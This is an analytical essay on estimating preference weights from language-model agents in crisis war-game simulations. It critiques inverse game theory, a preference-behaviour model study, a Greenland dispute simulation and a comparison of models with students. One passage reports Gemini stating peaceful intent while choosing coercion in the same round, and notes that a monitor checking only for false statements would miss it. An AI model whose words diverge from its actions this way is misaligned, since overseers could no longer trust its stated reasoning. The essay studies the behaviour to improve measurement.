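In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) assume that the researcher knows how the game works, that a few weights determine the payoffs, and that the observed play is a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibria include Nash equilibria, but also allow players to coordinate through a shared signal if none would gain by ignoring it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that, under these assumptions, a computer can find in a reasonable time payoffs consistent with the play for most standard families of games with many players, even though finding a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs can be very hard.

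If the researcher also has to work out whose actions affect whom, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. This can happen in a crisis with six governments, where it may be unclear whether Canada's payoff depends on what Russia does.

Finding consistent payoffs also establishes little by itself. If all payoffs are zero, any behaviour fits, because no agent can gain by deviating. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this case by requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1, but many solutions can remain. Their method describes all of them, so a researcher can see whether explaining the play requires a positive δ or only allows one. Observing several versions of a game narrows the set of solutions. In their example, drivers choose routes every day while different roads are closed.

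*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which only one set of weights fits the agents' choices. It assumes two players, payoffs that are linear in the weights, a known λ, and play in quantal response equilibrium. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the observed action frequencies provide m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. A two-by-two game provides only two equations, so it can't determine three weights however often the agents play it.

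When the condition holds, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving the error takes four times as many games. If it fails, Liao and colleagues report a region containing every set of weights consistent with the data, and more games won't shrink that region to a point. Virk and colleagues extend the result to an unknown λ. Their extension requires a fixed scale and play that isn't uniformly random, since uniformly random choices contain no information about what an agent wants.

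Both results are for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so they don't cover a war that hurts both sides. The equations still work for one agent at a time if the researcher knows what that agent expects its opponent to do, but the proofs don't guarantee that this condition holds in a crisis simulation. When play is only close to an equilibrium, *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) looks for weights that make the play an approximate equilibrium, though its guarantees cover only convex games.

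### The Preference-Behavior Model

The most thorough attempt to apply these ideas to language models comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their Preference-Behavior Model has one part for what an agent wants and another for how imperfectly it pursues it. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with δ and β, the first part is

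U = [m·((1 − a)·X + a·Y) − γ·|X − Y| + w·E] / 10

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that adds nothing to anyone's earnings. The altruism share a divides the material weight m between the two players' earnings, so an agent with a = 0 puts all of that weight on its own earnings. γ is inequality aversion, and w is the weight on the environment. To fix the scale, m, w and the absolute value of γ add up to 1.

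The second part turns these values into choices:

P(a) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − s)·P_far(a) + s·P_near(a)] + ε/n

P_far is the softmax choice probability for an agent that plans to the end of the game, possibly giving later rounds less weight. P_near is the choice probability for an agent that considers only the current round, and s is how often the agent chooses that way. P_far and P_near both include a bonus for repeating the previous action, and a bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of repeating it by 2.7. The lapse rate ε is how often the agent picks one of the n actions at random.

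Without these terms, a planning mistake would look like a preference. A low contribution to a common project could mean that the agent doesn't care about its partner, or that it hasn't considered how the partner will respond next round. In a crisis, an agent that imposes the same sanctions five times in a row could be retaliating or repeating itself.

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian methods to estimate all the parameters together. They start with a prior, which states how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and multiply it by the likelihood. Their prior favours consistent choices and full planning. The result is a range of plausible combinations instead of a single best one, so if low altruism and short-sighted planning explain the choices equally well, the range for altruism stays wide.

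Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) each played three games with a scripted partner. In a public goods game, contributions raised joint earnings in most scenarios but cost the contributor money. In a collective-risk game, low contributions could trigger a loss for both players, and in a resource game, overuse could exhaust a shared stock. Games lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the agent chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so there was no need to guess what the agent expected the partner to do.

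Each game had 500 scenarios, designed to separate the effects of the different motives. In some versions of the public goods game, for example, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment. The agents played 100 of the scenarios ten times each, to show how consistent their choices were, and the other 400 once. They played this full set under each of 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment, and once without a persona.

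### How well the estimates predict

To test the model, Abels and colleagues fitted it to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. It did better than a perfect planner with the preferences the persona prescribed, and better than a version that kept those preferences but estimated the agent's planning, repetition and lapses from its choices. The agents' departures from their personas were therefore partly systematic. A version that estimated the preferences but assumed near-perfect planning also did worse than the full model on most measures.

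Across the personas, the correlation between prescribed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the resource game. These high correlations are largely due to the personas with extreme weights. Personas with prescribed material weights of one third and one half had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48, so either the agents behaved alike or the method could barely detect the difference. The persona that cared only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the resource game. A role prompt that calls for "moderate respect for international law" may therefore not produce a δ halfway up the scale.

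Weights estimated in one game also helped predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues applied all the estimates to a new game without refitting them and compared the predictions with those of a perfect planner that knew the persona's preferences. In most comparisons, the transferred model predicted the agent's actual choice at least as often as the planner did, although it had no information about the persona. The exceptions were transfers to the resource game for Qwen and from the resource game to the public goods game for Muse. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best for all three models. The perfect planner is a weak baseline on some measures because it assigns almost no probability to any action except its preferred one.

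Short preference tests did much worse. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 tests, most adapted from experiments with people, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving some up for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models valued their own and the recipient's payoffs about equally in these tests, but in the games they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. In the final round of every game, each model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because no later rounds remained.

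This is a reason for caution about using β from an ultimatum game in a model of a crisis. But the study's tests had no opponent who could respond, so they differed from the games more than an ultimatum game differs from a threat. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game and persona. Nobody knows how well the weights would transfer to partners whose rules the agent doesn't know.

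### Adding norm costs and retaliation

The Preference-Behavior Model has no term for norms or retaliation. Some of its scripted partners stop contributing for one round after the agent contributes too little. If the agent responds by contributing even less, the model can explain this by self-interest, short-sightedness or habit, but not by a wish to hit back. To allow for that, a researcher could add to each round's utility

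− δ·v(a) + β·κ·Δx_other

where v(a) flags a broken norm and κ scores the partner's last action. The programming is fairly easy, because the model already keeps track of the history. An agent that plans ahead would also have to consider how its action changes the partner's next move, and so its own future κ.

Getting suitable data is harder. In the public goods game, withholding a token hurts the partner but also saves the agent money, so a vengeful agent and a selfish one make the same choice. The game needs an action that harms the partner and costs the agent money, such as paying to destroy some of the partner's earnings. It also needs pairs of scenarios in which the same contribution breaks a promise in one but not the other.

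Altruism is also hard to separate from reciprocity, because the total weight on the partner's payoff is m·a + β·κ. If every partner is hostile, κ is always −1 and only m·a − β can be estimated, so an altruistic agent with a strong wish to retaliate can look like an agent with neither. Friendly, neutral and hostile partners are therefore all necessary. Their future behaviour should be the same, because otherwise an agent might treat a hostile partner differently to influence what it does next.

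Because the weights must add up to 1, including δ and β in the sum would make the other weights smaller even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. Reporting each weight as a ratio to the material weight avoids this.

### Checks to run before interpreting the weights

The first check is a parameter recovery test, because the others mean little if it fails. The researcher picks weights, such as a δ of 2 and a β of 0.5, and uses them to simulate choices in the same situations and number of games as the real experiment. The estimator should return roughly those weights, and the researcher should repeat the test for many combinations, including some with weights of zero. Simulating an agent that only obeys its prompt is also useful. If the estimator gives that agent a β of 0.5, the same estimate for a real model is not evidence of retaliation.

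Abels and colleagues don't report a recovery test on simulated data. Comparing estimates with personas can't replace that test, because a mismatch could mean either that the estimator failed or that the model didn't follow its persona. Experiments with people can come closer to a recovery test. *Non-strategic Econometrics* compares its estimates with the values the experimenters assigned to participants, which tests the assumptions about behaviour as well as the estimator.

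Next, the weights should predict games that the researcher left out of the estimation. Leaving out random rounds makes the test too easy, because the missing rounds can be largely predicted from the rest of the same game. Abels and colleagues keep all rounds and repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the data split, along with variants that differ only in the environmental stakes. For a crisis simulation, the researcher should leave out whole disputes and compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the overall frequency of each action.

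A model can predict well even if its weights don't mean what their names suggest, so the researcher has to fit rival models to the same games. One rival could replace δ with a fixed preference for or against each action, and another could replace β with a tendency to repeat the last move. If a rival predicts the left-out games equally well, the data don't support calling the weight it replaced a norm cost or a wish to retaliate. If δ is 4 in one model and 1 in another that predicts equally well, the researcher should report that range.

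Estimates at the edge of the permitted range need separate treatment. When an agent makes the same choice nearly every time, the likelihood keeps rising as λ grows, so the program stops only at the limit the researcher set. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a limit of 20 for games with 300 rounds. If an agent cooperates in all 300 and cooperation is better by a fifth of the payoff range, the formula gives a λ of 32, which the limit reduces to 20, so the estimate shows only that λ is large.

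The lower limit can be more misleading. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so an agent that cooperates every time would have a negative λ, which the same formula raises to 0. An agent that chooses at random also gets 0, even though the cooperator is consistent and values something other than its own payoff. A researcher can widen the limits and fit the model again. If the estimate moves with the limit, it shouldn't go into an average or a ranking.

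Choices within a game are correlated, so the margins of error have to treat each game as the unit. With 50 games, the usual method is to draw 50 at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and estimate the weights again. This is repeated several hundred times, and the spread of the estimates gives the margin of error. If many games share a scenario, the researcher should draw whole scenarios instead, as Abels and colleagues do.

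## A published example from start to finish, the Greenland simulation

In May 2026, Adl and Williams published the simulation that comes closest to combining norm-violation costs and retaliation in one model of a crisis. They wrote three games about the dispute over Greenland, had eight language models act it out in several thousand runs, and estimated each model's preference weights from its choices. They also disclosed serious problems with their data in enough detail for readers to check which results are affected.

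The Greenland dispute was still open when the simulation paper was written. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) describes how President Trump repeatedly threatened to annex the island and, early in 2026, threatened to impose tariffs on European allies until it came under American control.

### One payoff function for both concerns

Adl and Williams give every actor the same formula and let the weights differ:

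u = α·Δx_own + β·κ·Δx_other − γ·|Δx_own − Δx_other| − δ·v − η·c

Δx_own and Δx_other are the changes an action makes to the actor's payoff and to the other side's. The flag v is 1 if the action breaks a norm, and c is 1 if it contradicts what the actor said in the previous round. A program sets c by searching the agent's earlier text for commitments. Adl and Williams expected a high α and a low δ for the United States, high β and δ for Denmark, high γ and δ for Greenland, and a negative β for Russia.

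They connect norms to retaliation through κ. In their theory, κ is +1 if the other side's action followed the norm and −1 if it broke it. A violation therefore costs the violator δ and also gives the victim a reason to hit back. They add the two effects together:

effective norm cost = δ + |β|·|Δ|

where |Δ| is the size of the harm to the victim.

This sum mixes the weights of two actors. If the United States breaks the norm, δ is its own reluctance to do so, but β is Denmark's willingness to accept losses for revenge. Suppose the American δ is 1, the Danish β is 2 and the harm is 1. If Denmark has no way to hurt the United States, the true cost is 1, but the formula still gives 3. As in the threat game, Denmark's anger deters the United States only through the retaliation that the United States expects. Taking both weights from a single model's estimates doesn't help, because the formula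 would then predict that a model's own vengefulness deters it from making threats.

Adl and Williams also drop the link between norms and retaliation when they estimate the weights. They use the κ shortcut, whose value depends on whether the other side's last action was cooperative, neutral or escalatory. A lawful naval exercise can be escalatory without breaking any norm. The estimated β therefore measures a response to escalation, and the effective norm cost does not enter the estimates. The shortcut is ambiguous here too, because each actor faces five others who all move at once, and any of them could be "the other side".

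The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of β. One table gives Denmark a negative β because it punishes coercion, and another gives it a high β for the same reason. In the equation, only a positive β rewards retaliation. All eight of the main β estimates are positive, which means that every model retaliates according to the equation but none does according to the paper's prose.

### How many allies have to act

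The two-player coercion game predicts that the United States will press and Denmark will give way unless somebody else steps in. The second game asks when NATO allies would. If n others are already defending the norm, an ally compares two payoffs:

joining = δB − K/(n + 1) + βΔx

staying out = αW − γP·n/N

B is the value of preserving the norm, K is the total cost of enforcing it, split equally among the allies who join, and Δx is the help that reaches the coerced ally. W is the benefit of avoiding a quarrel with the United States, P is the shame of standing aside while everyone else acts, and N is the number of allies.

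An ally loses a lot by joining and faces little shame for staying out when few others act, but joining can become the better choice as more do. The game can therefore settle with everyone enforcing or with nobody enforcing. The threshold n* is the number of others enforcing at which an ally is indifferent between joining and staying out. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's DKK 42 billion of Arctic defence spending as an attempt to get the allies past that threshold by going first.

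Setting the two payoffs equal gives a quadratic equation that a calculator can solve. Adl and Williams use an approximation instead:

n* ≈ (αW − δB + K)/(βΔx + γP/N) − 1

The approximation can fail badly. Let αW = 1, δB = 0.5, K = 2, βΔx = 0.05, γP = 1 and N = 10. With seven others enforcing, joining is worth 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 and staying out is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the threshold is exactly 7. The approximation gives 15.7, which is more allies than there are. It assigns the whole of K to each ally, which removes the cost sharing that makes the number of allies matter.

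The approximation can also be too low, because it counts the reciprocity benefit once for every ally who joins. If αW is 2 and βΔx is 0.5, the approximation gives a threshold of 4.8, but the exact threshold is 11.6, which ten allies could not reach.

Several weights also change meaning in this game. In the payoff function, δ is an actor's own reluctance to break a norm, whereas here it is the value of making others keep one. A government can easily have either of these without the other. The weight γ represents a dislike of unequal payoffs in the payoff function but a sense of shame here. A researcher therefore can't put the weights estimated from the simulation into the threshold formula.

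The simulation couldn't test the threshold in any case. It models NATO as a single agent, so the number of allies who enforce the norm never varies in the way the theory requires.

### Greenland's move and the cooperation condition

The third game adds Greenland. The United States chooses between coercion and the status quo, Denmark resists or yields, and Greenland either appeals to wider institutions or concedes. Adl and Williams compare two of the eight possible outcomes. The United States coerces in both. In the first, Denmark resists and Greenland appeals, and in the second, Denmark yields and Greenland concedes.

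They solve the game from the end. After coercion and Danish resistance, Greenland appeals if δB − K/(n + 1) is above −0.5, so the value it puts on the norm has to outweigh its share of the cost of building a coalition. Going back to the first move, they say that the United States is less likely to coerce when

3β + 4γ > α

If α is 1, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, the left side is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the condition holds, though neither term would be enough alone.

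The condition leaves out δ, although respect for self-determination is a large part of what Greenland's presence is meant to add. Like the effective norm cost, it also doesn't specify whose β and γ to use. The United States makes the decision, but the backlash that should deter it comes from Denmark and Greenland. Adl and Williams test the condition by inserting each model's own estimates.

### The experiment

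Three of the eight models were Chinese (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1), four were American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and one, Mistral Large 3, was European. In each game, six of them played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, all six saw the scenario and the history, then chose at the same time, so one game produced 30 choices.

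Besides the four escalatory actions, an agent could make a bilateral offer, appeal to an institution, appeal to values or concede, but it could not simply refuse. A Danish agent could resist only by appealing to an institution or to values, or by escalating, and the program counted reinforcing Greenland's defences as military posturing. The escalation rate therefore includes both coercion and resistance to it.

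Adl and Williams used four framings: a baseline, a coercion prime, a legal prime that stressed self-determination and *jus cogens*, and a mixed version. They also varied Russia's role prompt, which in half the design made Russia a spoiler that benefits from divisions in NATO. With three languages and 20 random seeds, they planned 3,840 games and completed 3,604 (94%).

That total is heavily weighted toward English. The plan called for 1,280 games in each language, but the archive, which includes 11 reruns, holds 2,572 in English, 526 in Danish and 517 in Chinese. Adl and Williams suggest completing the remaining 236 games, but filling the Danish and Chinese parts of the plan would take about 1,500.

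### What the agents did

Adl and Williams base their main conclusions on the English games.

| English games | Escalation rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.7% |
| Coercion prime | 28.6% |
| Legal prime | 10.9% |
| Russia with its ordinary role prompt | 22.2% |
| Russia as a spoiler | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all framings | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, all framings | 31.7% |

Agents cooperated 87% of the time in the baseline, although the two-player game predicts pressure. Adl and Williams conclude that coercion is a latent tendency that the framing brings out.

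All eight models became more escalatory under the coercion prime. The figures for individual models come from an index weighted 40% on contradicting earlier statements, 35% on escalation and 25% on norm violations. The index rose by 0.183 for Kimi and by 0.015 for Claude. A note in the paper labels these figures escalation rates, but their average rise of 0.115 doesn't match the 17.9-point rise in the escalation rate.

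The reported p-value for this effect is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ because the test treats every choice as independent. The actual evidence is weaker but still strong. The two framings cover about 1,265 games. Even under the conservative assumption that each game counts as a single yes-or-no observation, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 14 to 22 points.

The same mistake matters much more for the comparison between Chinese and Western models. Adl and Williams report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵⁹ from only three Chinese-origin models and five others. Even if all three had escalated more than the other five, chance alone would produce that split one time in 56. The split isn't perfect, since the coercion prime raised the index more for Mistral, a European model, than for DeepSeek. Their abstract also describes a difference when the models play the United States, but the reported test covers all six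 roles.

The theory predicted that a spoiler would make allies doubt each other and so increase escalation, but with Russia as the spoiler, the escalation rate fell by 6.1 points. Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious spoiler may push the other actors towards restraint and institutional appeals. That is possible, but the average includes Russia's own choices. A 37-point fall in Russia's escalation rate would account for the whole drop, even if the other five actors' rates didn't change. Comparing those five alone would show whether they escalated less. Elsewhere in the paper, Adl and Williams say they left the direction of this effect open, and the result gives little support to a theory that could accommodate either direction.

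They see more support for a tipping point in how the games unfold. Games that open with military posturing tend to escalate further, and games that open with offers tend to stay cooperative. But the mix of models in each game could explain this pattern equally well. A game with several escalatory models is more likely both to open with posturing and to continue with it, even if no model reacts to the others.

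Adl and Williams also read 120 selected games closely. In one, Gemini, playing the United States, wrote about inviting dialogue and chose a coercive action in the same round. They call this signal decoupling and warn that a monitor that checks only for false statements would miss it. One game can't show how common the pattern is, but it is a good reason to estimate δ from actions instead of rationales.

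### Whether broken norms made retaliation stronger

Adl and Williams say their results confirm a "norm-reciprocity multiplier", meaning that a violation provokes a stronger reaction because it is both unlawful and hostile. They infer this from the sizes of two framing effects and did not estimate an interaction between unlawfulness and hostility. The coercion prime raised the index by 0.116 on average, while the legal prime lowered it by only 0.051. In their view, a reminder of the law can strengthen the norm cost but can't undo the anger that coercion has already caused.

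The two numbers can't support this. They pool all six roles, so the same rise could come from an American agent making more threats, a Danish agent resisting them, or both. More threats would suggest a weaker norm cost, while more resistance would suggest retaliation. The primes are also different passages of text, and one may be more forceful than the other.

The index also differs from the escalation rate in how far it returns to baseline. Under the legal prime, the escalation rate is almost back at its baseline, so the gap that remains in the index must come from its other two parts, contradictions and norm violations. Working backwards from the index gives their combined contribution as about 0.03 at baseline, 0.09 under the coercion prime and 0.10 under the legal prime. Either the agents broke norms and contradicted themselves as much after a passage about international law as after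 one about coercion, or the figures come from different samples.

The legal prime's effect on escalation is doubtful. Adl and Williams say it lowered the rate from 28.6% to 10.9%, but the separate mixed framing suggests that the legal prime replaced the passage about coercion. If so, it should be compared with the baseline, and it made no difference relative to that.

The mixed framing should show whether a legal reminder still works when the prompt also includes coercion. The paper's main results omit the escalation rate for this framing, but we can estimate it from the other figures. If the four framings and the two versions of Russia each had similar numbers of games, the overall English rate was about 19%, which leaves about 26% for the mixed framing. That is close to the 28.6% for coercion alone, so the legal passage may have done little to restrain agents who also read about coercion.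 This estimate is rough, but anyone with the archive could calculate the actual rate.

### The recovered weights

The table gives the weights from the English sample and adds the left side of the cooperation condition.

| Model | α | β | γ | δ | η | 3β + 4γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 | 15.6 |
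| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.50 | 1.12 | 3.25 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 16.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.00 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.13 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 4.58 | −0.62 | 0.49 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 | 20.6 |

All eight models meet the condition, so it doesn't separate those that cooperate from those that escalate. Kimi meets it by the widest margin and escalates the most. Adl and Williams respond that the condition may be necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. However, no model fails it, so the data can't show that it is necessary.

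Kimi's γ of 5 may explain the puzzle. The inequality term penalises only the gap between the two payoff changes, so an action that hurts both sides equally incurs no penalty. A model that often chooses mutually damaging actions could therefore have a high estimated γ even if fairness plays no part in its choices. Kimi's γ and Mistral's α are also at the upper limit that Adl and Williams set for the estimates, so the best-fitting values could be higher.

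δ follows the escalation rates better. Claude has the highest δ and the lowest rate, while Kimi has the lowest δ and the highest rate. But this is partly circular. The estimator gives a low δ to a model that often chooses actions flagged as norm violations, and those overlap with the actions that count as escalatory. To show that δ explains restraint, it would have to predict behaviour in games that the estimator hadn't used.

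Each row also combines a model's choices in all six roles. GPT-5.4 has one δ for its play as the United States, Russia and Greenland, although the theory is about a coercer's δ and a victim's β. Adl and Williams fitted the roles separately in an appendix, and those estimates are more relevant to a builder.

Adl and Williams cite a proof by Liao and colleagues to support their claim that only one set of weights fits the data, but the proof is for two-player zero-sum games. The Greenland simulation has six players, several of whom could gain from the same settlement. Adl and Williams did confirm that the five features vary separately enough across the actions to estimate five weights.

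They also ran a parameter recovery test, which many studies of this kind omit. They drew 100 sets of weights, simulated 40 choices from each set, and estimated the weights from those choices. The average error ranged from 56% of the parameter's range for δ to 106% for η. They therefore advise readers to rely on the signs of the weights and the order of the models rather than the exact values.

That advice is sensible, but the test doesn't show that signs and rankings are reliable. Errors this large would often make both wrong. But the test may overstate random error, since the real estimates use about 9,000 to 10,600 choices per model. With that many independent choices, random error should be roughly 15 times smaller. A recovery test at the real sample size would be much more informative.

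The weights were fairly stable when Adl and Williams raised or lowered each payoff by 25%, one at a time. The largest shift in any weight was 0.245, which is small compared with an α of 4 or 5 but larger than the β of four of the models.

### Mock games and failed calls

A mock adapter, a program that stands in for the language model, produced some of the games in the archive. Adl and Williams identified these games from their call records, in which a mock reply typically took 2 milliseconds and a real one 24 seconds.

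| Language | Real | Mock | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,185 | 317 | 70 |
| Danish | 0 | 428 | 98 |
| Chinese | 0 | 415 | 102 |

Adl and Williams classed no Danish or Chinese game as real, so they withdrew their conclusions about language and based their confirmatory tests on the English sample. But that sample still includes all 317 mock games and all 70 uncertain ones, together about 15% of the English games. This follows from the number of observations. The 2,572 English games have 30 choices each, which gives 77,160, and subtracting the 23 choices they excluded for other reasons leaves 77,137, the size of the sample.

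The paper's figures also give some idea of how the mock games behave. Claude's escalation rate is 8.4% in English but 18.6% across all languages, which implies about 44% in Danish and Chinese. For Kimi, the same calculation gives 51%. Four of the eight actions are escalatory, so a program choosing at random would escalate 50% of the time.

If the English mock games are similar and spread evenly over the models, they account for more than half of Claude's 8.4%. Claude's real rate would then be about 3% and Kimi's about 29%, a wider gap than Adl and Williams report.

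Failed calls push the results in the other direction. When a technical error kept a model from responding, the program recorded a bilateral offer, so an outage looks like cooperation. At least one call failed in each of 524 games. One appendix gives a failure rate of 9.3% to 14.1% of rounds, depending on the model, while another gives about 3% for real English games. A 3% failure rate has a minor effect on the escalation rates, but a 14% rate is large enough to change the order of models with similar escalation rates.

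Adl and Williams reran their estimates without those 524 games and called the remaining 3,080 "clean". The mock adapter never failed, so this filter removed no mock games and raised their share of the data from 32% to more than 37%. The clean sample has 92,560 observations, more than the whole English sample, so it must also include Danish and Chinese games.

In this sample, β changes sign for DeepSeek, Grok and Kimi. Adl and Williams explain that β depends on the sequence of moves between players, which makes it sensitive to which games are included. The mock games could also have caused the changes. The comparison doesn't seem to start from the English estimates, because they describe η as changing from negative to positive for GLM and Kimi, but both estimates are already positive in the English table. For now, these results are not evidence that DeepSeek, Grok or Kimi retaliates.

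### Acquisition without threats

Adl and Williams also counted peaceful acquisitions, which they define as games in which the United States never escalates against Denmark or Greenland and one of them concedes to it or transfers an equivalent amount of value. They found 58 among the 3,080 clean games. DeepSeek achieved 32, Claude 17 and Kimi 9, and the other five models achieved none. They conclude that an adviser's choice of model could determine whether a peaceful route is visible.

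But 49 of the 58 games are in Danish or Chinese, and they classed no game in either language as a real model call. That leaves nine games in English, out of 2,037, and some of those could also be mock games.

At least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 games must be among the 49. All 32 follow the same sequence of five moves, which alternates offers with appeals to values and ends with an appeal to an institution. Adl and Williams describe this sequence as DeepSeek's playbook, but it is at least as likely that it came from a mock program that reuses its random seeds, which could also repeat a sequence exactly. The game they present as typical has seed 42, although the design uses only seeds 0 to 19. Their finding that the coercion prime halved the rate of peaceful acquisitions depends on the same 58 games.

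"Acquisition" is also too strong a word. In the typical game, Denmark concedes after the United States proposes extending the lease on the Pituffik base and sharing revenue. The real dispute ended with a larger concession. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, which the three governments signed in September 2026, lets the United States expand Pituffik and establish further defence areas. It also reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Sutherland notes that it stops short of an American takeover. Under Adl and Williams's definition, the same terms would have counted as an acquisition if no threats had come first.

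The action menu also has no option that matches the settlement. Denmark conceded on bases but not on sovereignty, whereas an agent in the simulation can only concede or not concede. A builder could fix this by listing separate concessions, each with its own payoff and norm flag.

### Which results are likely to hold

The rise under the coercion prime is the result most likely to appear again in a rerun. If the mock games are spread evenly over the framings, they dilute the effect, and the real rise is larger than 17.9 points. The mock games could have created the rise only if they were concentrated under the coercion prime. In the extreme case, 317 near-random games would make up about half of the games with that prime and could by themselves raise its escalation rate from 10.7% to about 28%.

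A large surplus of mock games under the coercion prime is very unlikely. A mock game replaces every model in it, so such a surplus would have raised Claude's index substantially, but the index rose by only 0.015. The contrast between Claude and Kimi is probably real too, because random choices make models look more alike.

The rise alone doesn't show why the agents escalated. β is positive for Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Mistral, and it stays positive in the clean sample. This is consistent with retaliation, but a rule such as "answer pressure with pressure" would fit the choices just as well.

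Much of the uncertainty about the data would be easy to remove. Adl and Williams labelled every game as real, mock or uncertain, so they could repeat each English analysis on the 2,185 real games without any new model calls. They could also drop the failed calls and report the United States, Denmark and Greenland separately.

The lack of a human comparison will take more work to fix. Adl and Williams acknowledge that nobody has had people play the same game, and they propose giving policy students or experts the same roles and eight actions. Until someone does, we can't tell from the 28.6% escalation rate whether the models are more aggressive than people would be.

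## Checking the simulation against human behaviour

Researchers who compare models with people use checks of very different strength, and a simulation can pass several of them while getting retaliation wrong.

### Six checks, from weak to strong

The table lists the checks from easiest to hardest to pass, with one way a poor simulation could still pass each.

| Check | How a poor simulation can pass |
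|---|---|
| The transcripts sound plausible | The models write like diplomats whatever they choose |
| The averages match | Every agent resists half of all threats at random, whereas half of the people always resist and half never do |
| The spread matches | The agents resist mild threats and yield to severe ones, whereas people do the opposite |
| A change in the scenario moves both by the same amount | People resist out of anger, and the agents because they expect a second demand |
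| One estimator gives both the same weights | The payoff function has no term for reputation, so people's concern for reputation and the agents' wish for revenge both end up in β |
| The agents predict human choices that played no part in building them | The new situations hardly differ from the old ones |

A simulation can pass a harder check and still fail an easier one. For example, resistance might rise by ten percentage points in both people and agents when a threat breaks a treaty, but from a baseline of 20% in people and 60% in agents. That error would be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether legality matters, but not to someone who wants to know how often threats succeed.

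### Students and models with the same menus

The closest matched comparison of models with people is in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026). It used four crisis exercises that instructors had written for graduate students in the United States, covering the Middle East, US-China rivalry over trade and Taiwan, the Arctic, and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one actor, such as Qatar or China. In each round, the group made an economic, a security and a diplomatic choice, each from a menu of three to six options. Six models received the same briefings and menus, and the researchers counted how often each model chose the same option as the students.

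| Model | Agreement in round 1 (63 decisions) | Agreement in round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A program that chose at random would agree with the students 33% of the time on a menu of three options and 17% of the time on a menu of six. No second-round figure is above 33%. The menus for the United States in the Taiwan exercise had five or six options, so random choices would agree about 19% of the time. If the other menus were as long, Gemini and ChatGPT did slightly better than chance in the second round.

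The first-round results are better evidence of similarity. With 63 decisions, Gemini's 0.54 has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so even the lower end is above chance. The true margin is probably wider because each group contributed three decisions. There are too few decisions to rank the top four models, and Grok's 0.25 is consistent with random choice.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to the growing complexity of the scenarios, but their published prompt suggests a simpler explanation. It has the model choose for every actor in both rounds in a single reply, whereas the students heard and discussed the first round's results before playing the second. The second round therefore compares models with people who, unlike them, had seen the first round's results.

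The wildfire exercise also accounts for some of the fall. It had only one round and the highest agreement, so its 18 decisions raise the first-round figures but aren't included in the second-round figures. If Gemini matched two thirds of those decisions, its first-round agreement in the other three exercises was about 49%.

It is also unclear how much agreement a good simulation should reach. Only one group of students played each actor, and a second group might have agreed with the first only half the time. In that case 0.54 would be as close to human behaviour as anyone could expect.

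Exact matching also counts all mismatches as equally wrong. Playing the United States, the students proposed a summit with China, while ChatGPT and Gemini chose a phone call. Exact matching scores the phone call no better than it would score lifting every tariff. The exercises also rate each option's severity, and the average severity rose between rounds for both people and models. This rise may not be escalation, because the ratings measure how drastic an action is rather than how hostile it is. Lifting all tariffs is rated "High", the same as military operations against China.

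Agreement was lowest in the Arctic exercise, which was partly about the dispute between the United States and Europe over Greenland. Each round had at most 15 decisions, so this is only weak evidence that models are a poor substitute for people in the Greenland simulation. As Solopova and colleagues point out, none of these figures measures the quality of the decisions. A model that disagreed with the students could have chosen the better policy.

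### Experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

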